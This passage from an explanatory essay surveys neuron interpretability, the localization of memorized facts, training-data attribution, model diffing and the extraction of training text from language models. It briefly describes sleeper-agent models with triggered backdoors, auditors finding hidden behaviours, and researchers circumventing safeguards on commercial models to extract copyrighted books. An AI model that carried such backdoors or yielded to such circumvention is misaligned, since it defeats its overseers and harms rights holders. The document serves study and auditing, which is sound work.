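For language models, Cammarata relies mainly on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights. In recent language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive for some inputs and strongly negative for others, with opposite effects on the model's calculation. Cammarata counts each end of this range, called a pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots, while about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. A neuron that responded to tax law at one end and to Portuguese at the other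 would count as two poles with one job each, although most researchers would call the whole neuron polysemantic.

Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, he had interpreted only 1.7% of them. With current tools, he finds that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

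Part of the jump from 1.7% to 90% might come from a change of standard. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the essay but warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The GPT-2 XL result at least uses the same model. But the 2023 figure counted neurons that an automated method could interpret, while the new one counts neurons with one main meaning, so better tools and a looser criterion could both have raised the percentage.

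### How much "one main job" covers

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

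The definition leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how to treat weak activations and on whether, say, related idioms in two languages count as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In small samples that he examined more closely, he judged about 97% of neurons free of arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. He asks readers to treat any single score as a rough guide.

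A scientist who wants to know whether a network packs concepts together at random can reasonably ignore a neuron's weak activations and its responses to related concepts. Someone who has to decide who may use a model needs to know about those related responses too. If the phone company labelled a neuron "complaints about bills", the label could correctly describe what the neuron mainly responds to but omit a related response to one customer's case.

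Nanda also objects that it may be possible to understand some of what a neuron does but hard to guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron that recognizes pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but with ordinary data too, two neurons with harmless labels can jointly produce something that neither label suggests.

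According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure is probably so far below Cammarata's 90% mostly because the two are measuring different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose main job he can name, while Hilton presumably means an account of how the model produces its behaviour, which would require far more than naming neurons.

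### Testing neurons by their effects

Researchers can avoid some of this argument by measuring what happens when they change or remove neurons. Nine months before Cammarata's essay appeared, Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder features as a basis for tracing circuits, the sets of internal units that together produce a particular output. A sparse circuit has few units, so it is easier for a person to follow.

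Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features, and as faithful to the model's behaviour. A main reason for using an autoencoder had been that only a few of its features are active on each input. If the original neurons do equally well, the autoencoder adds a source of error for little benefit. But the finding concerns how many units are involved in a task, and some of those neurons may still be hard to interpret.

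Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. It covers a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results don't test the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B. The researchers also accept that whether a neuron has one meaning depends on what counts as a single concept. They therefore trace which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, and group its activity by function. Most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but the researchers acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic.

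The model has many groups of neurons called experts and uses only some of them for each token. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each input, the model's average prediction error rose by 2.9%. This is good evidence that the model's predictions depend mostly on a small share of strong activations. It is weaker evidence about rare records, because the average error over a large body of text would barely change if the model lost Maria Lindqvist's phone number.

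The team also tested descriptions of the neurons that AI agents had written after experimenting on them. A judge model that saw only a description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a passage about the Titanic, for example, has little in common with most random text. In a harder test, the judge had to estimate the neuron's activation on each token. Replacing the real activations with these estimates undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off. This result covers only strong activations, but it means the descriptions captured much of what the neurons contributed.

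Shone and Dunlap (2026) give further support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published on 23 November. They argue that earlier researchers paid too much attention to what activates a neuron and too little to what it adds to the output. For example, one neuron in an eight-billion-weight Llama model is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. The neuron looks polysemantic because these subjects are unrelated, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name.

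Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes neurons in different parts of the model easier to compare.

Individual facts were less compact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. This is encouraging for someone who already knows a fact and wants to see how the model recalls it, but less useful to someone who doesn't know which facts are there.

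### What an input triggers and what the file contains

Most interpretability tools depend on activations. A researcher runs chosen texts through the model, records which neurons or features become active, and looks for a description that fits. This reveals only what those texts triggered. To list everything the weights contain, the researcher would need to know what every possible text could trigger, including texts nobody has thought of trying.

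Suppose the phone company labels all the neurons in its fine-tuned model using 100,000 web pages, none of which mentions Ms Lindqvist. The neurons that help to produce her number would still receive labels, perhaps "phone numbers", "the digit 5" and "Scandinavian surnames", and every label could be accurate. But her number would depend on how these neurons act together when her name appears, and the labels wouldn't show that, just as the label "John" wouldn't show which Johns the model has information about.

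A sparse autoencoder has the same limitation, since it learns its features from activations on a sample of text. A feature specific to Ms Lindqvist could appear only if the sample included something that activated it. The company could add her name to the sample, but then it would be looking for a record it already suspected was there. Tracing one known record through the network is a narrower task with its own methods.

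In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire's work, testingthewaters (2026) also focuses mainly on the choice of texts. The author asks which documents Goodfire used and whether the descriptions hold up on gibberish, malicious prompts and the rare tokens that make models behave erratically. The author suggests that a fair test is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt. These questions matter especially for planted behaviours, because an attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary documents never contain.

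Goodfire's results illustrate how much ordinary text can miss. Using only written descriptions of neurons, a model wrote passages that activated them more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence for the descriptions, but it also means that the collection didn't show the neurons' full range. Tigges and colleagues report that one neuron for Colorado has a second, rare function connected with tornadoes. A smaller sample of text could easily have missed that function, and a detail from a single customer transcript would be far rarer.

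Even a complete set of reliable labels would leave some neurons unexplained. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 1.64 million in total. If 2–4% are unexplained, that is between 33,000 and 66,000 neurons. Cammarata counts in poles, which doubles these numbers. He estimated the share from audits, so he hasn't listed exactly which neurons are unexplained.

Each of those neurons has 15,360 weights of its own, so the unexplained ones, though a small percentage of the model, account for roughly 500 million to 1 billion weights. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured in small models, these weights could hold 230 to 450 megabytes, enough for tens of millions of random seven-digit phone numbers. Nothing suggests that they hold such records, and the explained neurons could store records too.

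The percentages also leave out every part of the model that isn't a neuron. In Qwen3-32B, neurons account for about three-quarters of the weights. Most of the rest belong to attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token's position to another's. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects attention to need a different tool from the one that works for neurons, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

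Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives less priority to breaking models down completely into understandable components, which used to be its main focus. The team has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for bad intentions that the models don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Both tasks start from something the model is doing, so neither requires a list of everything in the weights.

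Some methods start from the weights. Each neuron's contribution to the output is its activation multiplied by a fixed list of numbers in the file, so an inspector can estimate which words the neuron favours without finding a text that activates it. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in the fine-tuned models. The phone company could do the same, because it still has the general model it started from. That would show which neurons the support transcripts had changed most, but the company would still have to work out whether the changes encoded a customer's details or just the usual wording of a support call.

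## Finding where one fact or record is stored

The phone company might have Maria Lindqvist's record and want to know which weights in its fine-tuned model store it. Or it might have only the weights and want to know whose records they store. Researchers have developed many methods for the first task, which they call localization. These methods don't work for the second task, because each one starts by running the model on the record, or on a prompt meant to elicit it, and then looks for the parts of the model that mattered.

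Anyone who uses these methods to look for unknown records has to guess what the records are. That is feasible for a phone number, since a computer can try all ten million seven-digit numbers. But there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so the company can't try everything a customer might have told the help line.

### Causal tracing, step by step

The best-known localization method is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to look for facts in GPT-2 XL. One of their examples is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Inside the model, each token of the prompt has a list of numbers called a hidden state, and every layer updates it. Causal tracing measures how much each hidden state contributes to the right answer:

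1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the prompt, saves every hidden state and notes the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but replaces one hidden state, for one token at one layer, with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers then continue from there.
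4. The researcher repeats the restored run for every token and layer, and compares how far each replacement brings back the right answer.

A convenient measure of the result is

recovery = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

where each p is the probability of "Seattle" in that run. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced a nearly identical prompt. The probability was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one state raised it to 0.47, say, the recovery would be 0.469 / 0.922, or 51%. In practice, researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once.

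Meng and colleagues averaged the results for 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 of 48 and the last token of the subject's name ("le" in "Needle", for example), brought back 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the contribution of middle-layer neurons at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that neurons in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes processing its name.

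But hidden states are activations, which the model computes again for every prompt. To show that the weights of those layers store the facts, Meng and colleagues edited them. For instance, they calculated a change to one middle layer that would make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

### Why a successful edit doesn't show where a fact was

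If causal tracing finds where the weights store a fact, editing that fact should work best at the layer that tracing identifies. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They edited each fact at several layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where such edits are usually made, and close to zero at most other layers. Tracing also placed many facts outside the range of layers that researchers normally edited, although editing within that range had worked for those facts too.

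The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the causal tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. This comparison is slightly biased against causal tracing, because the edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so little variation remained to explain once the layer was known.

The high success rate weakens Meng and colleagues' argument. If an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is poor evidence that the layer stored the original fact, because the edit may just add a stronger signal that overrides it. A company that edited its model to give a false number for Ms Lindqvist could get the false number every time and still have the real one in the model file.

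Hase and colleagues found a closer relationship between tracing results and editing success when they made the editing task resemble causal tracing, by requiring the edited model to give the correct answer despite a noisy prompt. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

Both papers studied models that are now old. Researchers have since moved from single layers to circuits and begun to compare the circuits they find with random ones. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) looked for the parts of a Llama model with eight billion weights that answer questions about hazardous biology. Using 50 known examples, they ranked the model's layers by how much their neurons contributed to the answers. They then altered weights in the top-ranked layers to remove the knowledge and measured how much the contributions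 there had changed, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the circuit no longer works as before. The score was 1.143 for the circuit they found and 0.743 for a random circuit of the same size.

The ranking was therefore informative, but a random choice achieved about two-thirds of the effect. Sadhu and colleagues also cite two studies that cast doubt on whether such circuits reliably show what to change. The circuit was also large. It comprised the neurons of ten layers, and after further filtering it covered 3.2% of the model's weights, or about 250 million. The highest-ranked layers were mostly the last few in the model, whereas Meng and colleagues had pointed to the middle layers. The models and kinds of knowledge differ, so neither result refutes the other, but a company couldn't rely on either to locate information in its own model.

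### Testing the methods on memorized text

A fact such as the location of the Space Needle appears in thousands of documents, so a specific text that the model has memorized is a closer comparison for a customer record. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) built two tests of methods for locating such text in a model.

In one test, researchers chose where the information would be stored. They took sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on older text. For each sentence, they picked a small random share of the neurons and trained only the output weights of those neurons until the model had memorized the sentence. They then used five localization methods to try to find those neurons.

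The most accurate method, called Hard Concrete, looks for the smallest set of neurons that still lets the model reproduce the text. When the sentence was stored in 0.1% of the neurons and the method was allowed to name 0.5%, it found more than 80% of the right ones in three of the four models. In a model with 300,000 neurons, that would mean naming 1,500 neurons and including at least 240 of the 300 that mattered, whereas random guessing would find one or two. At least 1,200 of the 1,500 named neurons would still be wrong, because only 300 hold the sentence.

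The other test used passages that the models had memorized in ordinary training, so nobody knows where the models store them. Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that a method identified for one passage, then measured how many of its tokens the model still predicted correctly. They also checked the other memorized passages, which should have been unaffected. The table gives the results of switching off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete identified.

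| Model | Fall in accuracy on the target passage | Fall on other memorized passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) | 57.1 points | 4.8 points |
| Pythia (2.8 billion) | 53.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Pythia (6.9 billion) | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |

Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy by half a point at most, so the method had found neurons that mattered to the target. But switching off those neurons also made the model worse at predicting other passages, and the model could still predict a good part of the target with 0.5% of its neurons switched off. Another method did less damage to other passages but erased less of the target.

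Much of the damage was to similar texts. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one mailing address also made the model forget other addresses. The method may have been imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for many addresses, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. If the phone company's model shares neurons in this way, even a perfect method would find no part of it that held Ms Lindqvist's record and nobody else's.

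Chang and colleagues also compared switching off neurons throughout GPT-2 XL with switching off the same number in a single layer. Spreading them across layers erased far more of the target passage, except in comparison with the bottom layer, where switching off neurons also badly damaged every other passage.

### What a memorized passage borrows from general ability

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for the shared neurons. They took a snapshot of a Pythia model and continued training two copies of it on the same data, but for one copy, the treatment model, they added passages that the original had never seen. The other copy was the control, so any difference between the two should come from the added passages.

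The researchers examined 2,000 tokens from 120 passages that the treatment model had memorized. The control model predicted about 25% of these tokens correctly, even though it had not trained on the passages. A model that has learned English can often supply the next word of a common phrase, or close a bracket, without having memorized the text.

For the remaining tokens, they copied internal states from the treatment model into the control while both processed the same prompt. Copying a state at the last layer made the control produce the next memorized token 85% of the time. But copying any one state almost never made it produce four memorized tokens in a row, so no single state from the prompt contained the passage.

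They then gave one layer of the control the input that layer had received in the treatment model, and let the control compute the result with its own weights. In most layers, this worked more than half as often as copying the treatment model's result. The control had never trained on the passage, so the treatment model must have relied largely on skills that both copies had. In a few early layers the proportion was only about 30%, which suggests that the weights there stored something specific to the passages.

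Training changes a model's weights more where its prediction is badly wrong than where it is nearly right. For example, a transcript might contain the sentence "Ms Lindqvist's phone number is 555-0142, and she missed two payments in March." The model already predicts most of the wording well, so training changes little except at the unpredictable points, such as the digits and the number of payments. When the model later reproduces the sentence, it generates "phone number is" with the same weights it uses for everyone. Removing those weights would damage the model, and the small adjustments that produce the digits are not labelled.

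A model relies less on its general ability to reproduce a phone number alone than to reproduce a sentence. Huang and colleagues also trained models on passages with the tokens in random order, which were mostly harder to memorize than the originals. In passages without a clear structure, the memorized tokens depended more on rare tokens in the prompt. The surname Lindqvist could be such a token, which might make her number easier to trace than a paragraph of ordinary prose. All of this evidence comes from small models. The copying experiments used a model with only 160 million weights, though the researchers saw similar patterns of dependence on the prompt in one with 6.9 billion.

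Sometimes a model can reproduce a passage without having stored it. Huang and colleagues studied passages that the 6.9-billion-weight model could reproduce even though they seemed to be rare in its training data. More than half were templates in which the prompt already supplied the variable content, and another 17% followed a pattern such as a number sequence. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) also concludes that models guess a significant share of the text that people can extract from them. An inspector who tried to locate such a passage would find only the parts of the model that handle templates and sequences.

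Researchers also disagree about which layers matter for text that a model has memorized. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), a study of a model with 125 million weights, points to the lower layers and especially to one attention head (a unit of the attention mechanism). *Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts this with a later finding that switching off attention in the highest layers also reduces verbatim recall. Both findings could be true if recall takes several steps, because interrupting any one of them would stop it. An experiment that interrupts one step doesn't show where the others are.

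The location may also depend on how much of the passage is already in the prompt. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) found that circuits that could start a memorized passage could also continue it, but some circuits could only continue it. A search that begins in the middle of Ms Lindqvist's transcript might therefore miss the parts of the model that respond to her name.

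### Tracing an output to training documents

Suppose the model gives Ms Lindqvist's number to a caller, and the company wants to know which transcript it came from. Training-data attribution addresses this by estimating how much each training document affected a given output. The influence of a document z on an output y is

influence(z, y) = L(y, trained without z) − L(y, trained with z)

where L is the model's error on y. A positive value means that training on z made the model more likely to produce y.

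The one-weight model from the opening example is small enough that we can calculate this kind of effect exactly. After training on both customers, it predicts a 0.70 probability that a new customer who has called twice will renew. Without the first customer's record the probability would be 0.59, and without the second customer's it would be 0.82. The first record therefore raised the prediction by 0.11, and the second lowered it by 0.12.

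For a large model, this would require a new training run for every document. As Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, explain, the cost is prohibitive. Researchers can leave out whole subsets of the data instead, as Zhang and colleagues did to measure counterfactual memorization. Another option is to estimate the effect from the finished model with an influence function, a tool from statistics:

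influence(z, y) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training documents. The gradient ∇L(z) lists, for each weight, how fast the error on z changes as that weight increases. H is a table of how the gradient of the average training error changes as the weights change. Roughly, a document has a large positive influence if learning it changes the weights in a way that also makes the output more likely.

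For a model with eight billion weights, H would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to use a much smaller approximation. Each gradient has eight billion entries. Stored as 16-bit numbers, the gradients for 100,000 transcripts would take up 1.6 petabytes, unless the company compressed them or recalculated them for every query. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a point where small changes no longer reduce the error, which is rarely true of a large language model.

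Even an exact calculation of influence can miss the source of an output. If five transcripts contain Ms Lindqvist's number, each could have an influence close to zero, because the model could still learn the number from the other four. The call-recording notice had almost no counterfactual memorization for the same reason. A model also uses general ability to produce a memorized sentence, so the most influential documents may include some that taught it how such sentences are usually worded.

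A company that still has its training data and already has a suspicious output can use attribution to choose which transcripts to check, but attribution doesn't locate anything in the weights. An outsider with only the weights file can't use it, because the formula requires the training documents.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

A company that has fine-tuned a model can narrow the search without specifying a record to look for, by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model. Researchers call this model diffing, and Anthropic likens it to the tools programmers use to see what has changed between two versions of a program.

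Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's is easy, since each weight in one file has a counterpart in the other. If the company trained a LoRA adapter, the adapter already contains the whole difference. But ordinary fine-tuning changes most of the weights slightly, and a list of eight billion small differences is no easier to read than the original file. Researchers therefore compare what the neurons or features in the two models respond to and what effects they have.

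Anthropic tested two ways of comparing features on sleeper agents, models with a planted behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The first follows features through the stages of fine-tuning, and needs both versions of the model and the data used to train each. The second trains a single set of features, called a crosscoder, on the activations of both models. It needs less information and can compare models with different designs, but it was less sensitive than the first method. The crosscoder found the features connected with the planted behaviour but couldn't separate them from many others that had also changed.

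Features that exist in only one of the two models are the obvious place to look for new information, but Anthropic found that they tend to be active on many inputs and have several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret. Experiments with toy models suggest that this is partly a side effect of the method. A shared feature helps describe both models at once, so training pushes the crosscoder to use most of its limited number of features for what the models have in common.

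An auditor could also compare the two models' neurons without a crosscoder. The neurons that changed most might point to a trained-in behaviour, even if the auditor didn't know what to look for. Of the methods described here, this comes closest to a search for unknown contents. However, a trained-in behaviour is easier to find than a customer record, because many training examples usually reinforce it. A number from a single transcript may leave only a faint trace among the changes caused by all the other transcripts.

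The comparison also requires the base model's weights, which someone who receives only the fine-tuned file may not have. A model trained from scratch has no base model. The comparison also won't reveal anything the base model had already memorized, because that information is in both files. If the base model's developer trained it on a web page containing Ms Lindqvist's number, the company could examine every change it had made without finding the number.

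The company could make a more precise comparison for one customer. It could repeat the fine-tuning with the same settings and order of examples but without her transcript, then compare the two fine-tuned models, much as Huang and colleagues compared their treatment model with a control. Her transcript would then account for nearly all of the difference. But this only works if the company already knows which customer to look for.

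## Extracting training data, and what it proves

A company that can't find a record inside its model can still use an extraction test to see whether the model will output it. Like localization, the test starts from a text the researcher already has, but it doesn't require any theory of how the network works. Most of the evidence about what large models have memorized comes from extraction tests.

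### Completing a passage

Researchers usually take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 as a prompt, and compare its output with the other 50 (about 38 words). They call the extraction verbatim if all 50 tokens match. This method works better on models that simply continue a text than on chatbots, which tend to reply to it (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*).

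Many early studies used greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable next token. The same prompt then gives the same output every time, so one query settles whether a passage passes. But many products pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and their output varies. Probabilistic extraction therefore measures the chance that one attempt produces the whole continuation:

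p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each term is the probability of the next correct token, given the prompt and all the correct tokens before it. To calculate p, researchers run the complete passage through the model once and record the probability of each token, without generating any text.

### Why a single query says little

Suppose the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.9. Then p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so a person who tries once will almost certainly get something else and may conclude that the model doesn't know the passage. The probability of at least one success in n independent attempts is

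1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that all n attempts fail. In this example, 100 attempts have a 40% chance of producing the passage and 1,000 attempts have a 99.4% chance. As Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, researchers can also turn the formula round to find how many attempts a given chance of success requires. For a 95% chance, it is 580.

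Greedy decoding would have produced this passage on the first attempt, because a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the most probable one. But if, at one point in the passage, the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.5, greedy decoding fails every time. Random sampling still produces the passage in about 0.23% of attempts, so 1,000 attempts have a 90% chance of producing it at least once. Lemley and Cooper note that studies based on greedy decoding have missed large amounts of extractable text.

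Extraction can take few attempts even when p is low. Beam search follows several promising continuations at once and keeps the most probable. According to Cooper and colleagues, it can often produce a nearly exact version of a passage on the first try when p is only about 0.1%.

The result can also depend on how the model generates text. Diffusion language models start with blanks and can fill in several at a time, in any order. Luo and colleagues found that these models were more likely to reproduce training text exactly when they filled in fewer blanks per step. The weights were the same in each case, so an extraction result reflects both the model and how it was used.

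### Near-verbatim matches

A test that requires an exact match counts a passage as not extracted if the model replaces one comma with a semicolon. For short passages, researchers can instead accept any output within a set number of changes from the original. This makes sense for a passage from a novel, but not for a phone number, since a number with one wrong digit may belong to somebody else.

Whole books need a different method, because a single skipped line puts every later word out of position. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, search the output for runs of words that match the book. They join runs separated by no more than two words and discard any that are still shorter than 20 words. Then they join the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and keep only blocks with at least 100 matching words. The result is

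near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining blocks / words in the book

The measure leaves out the words in the gaps and can miss passages that the model produces in the wrong order, so it tends to understate how much of the book the model reproduced.

### Ruling out lucky guesses

An output is evidence of memorization only if the model is very unlikely to have produced it without training on the text. Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token continuation as extracted if the model's probability of producing it is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. To check this threshold, they tested Llama models on four books published after the models' training had ended. One was the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most predictable of its roughly 62,000 overlapping passages had a probability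 below 10⁻¹⁵.

A compression program using the model would need about 50 bits to encode a passage with that probability, and 10 bits for a passage at the 0.1% threshold. If the novel is typical, then for a passage that only just counts as extracted, training on its text saved at least 40 bits.

But those words may have come from another document. Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model trained without whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They could extract only a few passages, which were famous quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had presumably learned them from other documents. Likewise, if the phone company's model produced Ms Lindqvist's number, the company couldn't assume that it came from the support transcripts.

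Short strings are weaker evidence of memorization than long passages. Suppose a model has memorized nothing about Ms Lindqvist but has learned that local phone numbers start with 555. Each random guess at the other four digits of her number has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so 1,000 guesses have a 9.5% chance of including the right number. A report of a successful extraction should therefore give the number of attempts. In their later study on the first principles of extraction, Cooper and colleagues warn that people who cite such research in lawsuits don't always check whether the procedure was valid.

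### From fragments to whole books

In an early demonstration published in 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of verbatim training sequences, some of them rare and sensitive, using only a model's outputs, as Luo and colleagues summarize it. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT. They didn't know what OpenAI had trained it on, so they counted an output only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used. Their longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

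These studies usually report an average over many random passages, which is a poor guide to how much of a particular work the model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues took random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, and could extract only about 0.6% of them from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet the same model had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

They therefore tested 200 books individually on 14 open-weight models. Half of the books were a random sample from Books3, and the researchers chose the rest, including many popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They started a new 100-token passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. The table shows the share of two books that lay in extractable continuations at different minimum values of p. Books3 was part of the training data for all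 three models in the table.

| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
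| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most books resembled *Sandman Slim*. Even in Llama 3.1 70B, the model that memorized the most, most books had less than 2% of their text in extractable passages. The share tended to be much higher for popular books, but not in every model. For *The Alchemist*, it was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B and 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B, an Alibaba model of about the same size. Newer Llama models generally memorized more of a given book than older ones of similar size.

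The result also depends on how much of the book the researcher puts in the prompt. With 50-token prompts, about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but with 800-token prompts, nearly 80% was. This is good evidence of memorization, but it isn't a practical way to pirate a novel, because a person who needs 800 tokens of a book to get the next 50 already has a lot of the book.

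For the near-complete copy of *Harry Potter*, the researchers supplied only six tokens from the book's opening. Their program then generated 50 tokens at a time with beam search, using the model's own output as the next prompt. The only other text they supplied was chapter headings, which the program inserted where the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter.

### Books from commercial products

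Commercial products have safeguards that a downloaded model may lack. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four such products. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with direct requests to continue a book, but the researchers had to circumvent the safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The table gives their results for the first *Harry Potter* book.

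| Product | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers chose different settings for each product to extract as much text as they could, so the figures don't show which products have memorized more. GPT-4.1's 4% partly reflects its refusal to continue after the first chapter. Further experiments showed that it had memorized text from later chapters too.

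Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The exceptions were mainly from Claude, which also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. None of the four products got past the opening test for *The Duchess War*, a less famous romance novel, or for a novel published after their training ended. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. Grok 3 produced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which is about 3,700 words.

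Newer models have replaced all four, so the percentages don't describe current products. They also don't show how often ordinary users receive memorized text, because the researchers were trying to extract it. Lemley and Cooper call accidental output of memorized text "regurgitation" and say its frequency is poorly understood.

### Text that a model holds but doesn't normally produce

A book's text may still be in a model's weights even if the model refuses to reproduce it or produces only a loose imitation. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested this with 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full passages, then prompted them with summaries of books kept out of the fine-tuning data, without including any passages from those books.

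Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced on average 7.4% of the words in a book, and never more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with runs of more than 460 words. The researchers ran the full comparison only on GPT-4o because of the cost, but smaller trials of the other two models before fine-tuning gave similar results.

To get the 85–90% figure, the researchers generated 100 outputs for each passage and counted every word of the book that appeared in any matching run of at least five words. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a model recited most of a book from start to finish. Some of the shortest matches are ordinary phrases, although control tests indicated that chance explained only a small part of the result.

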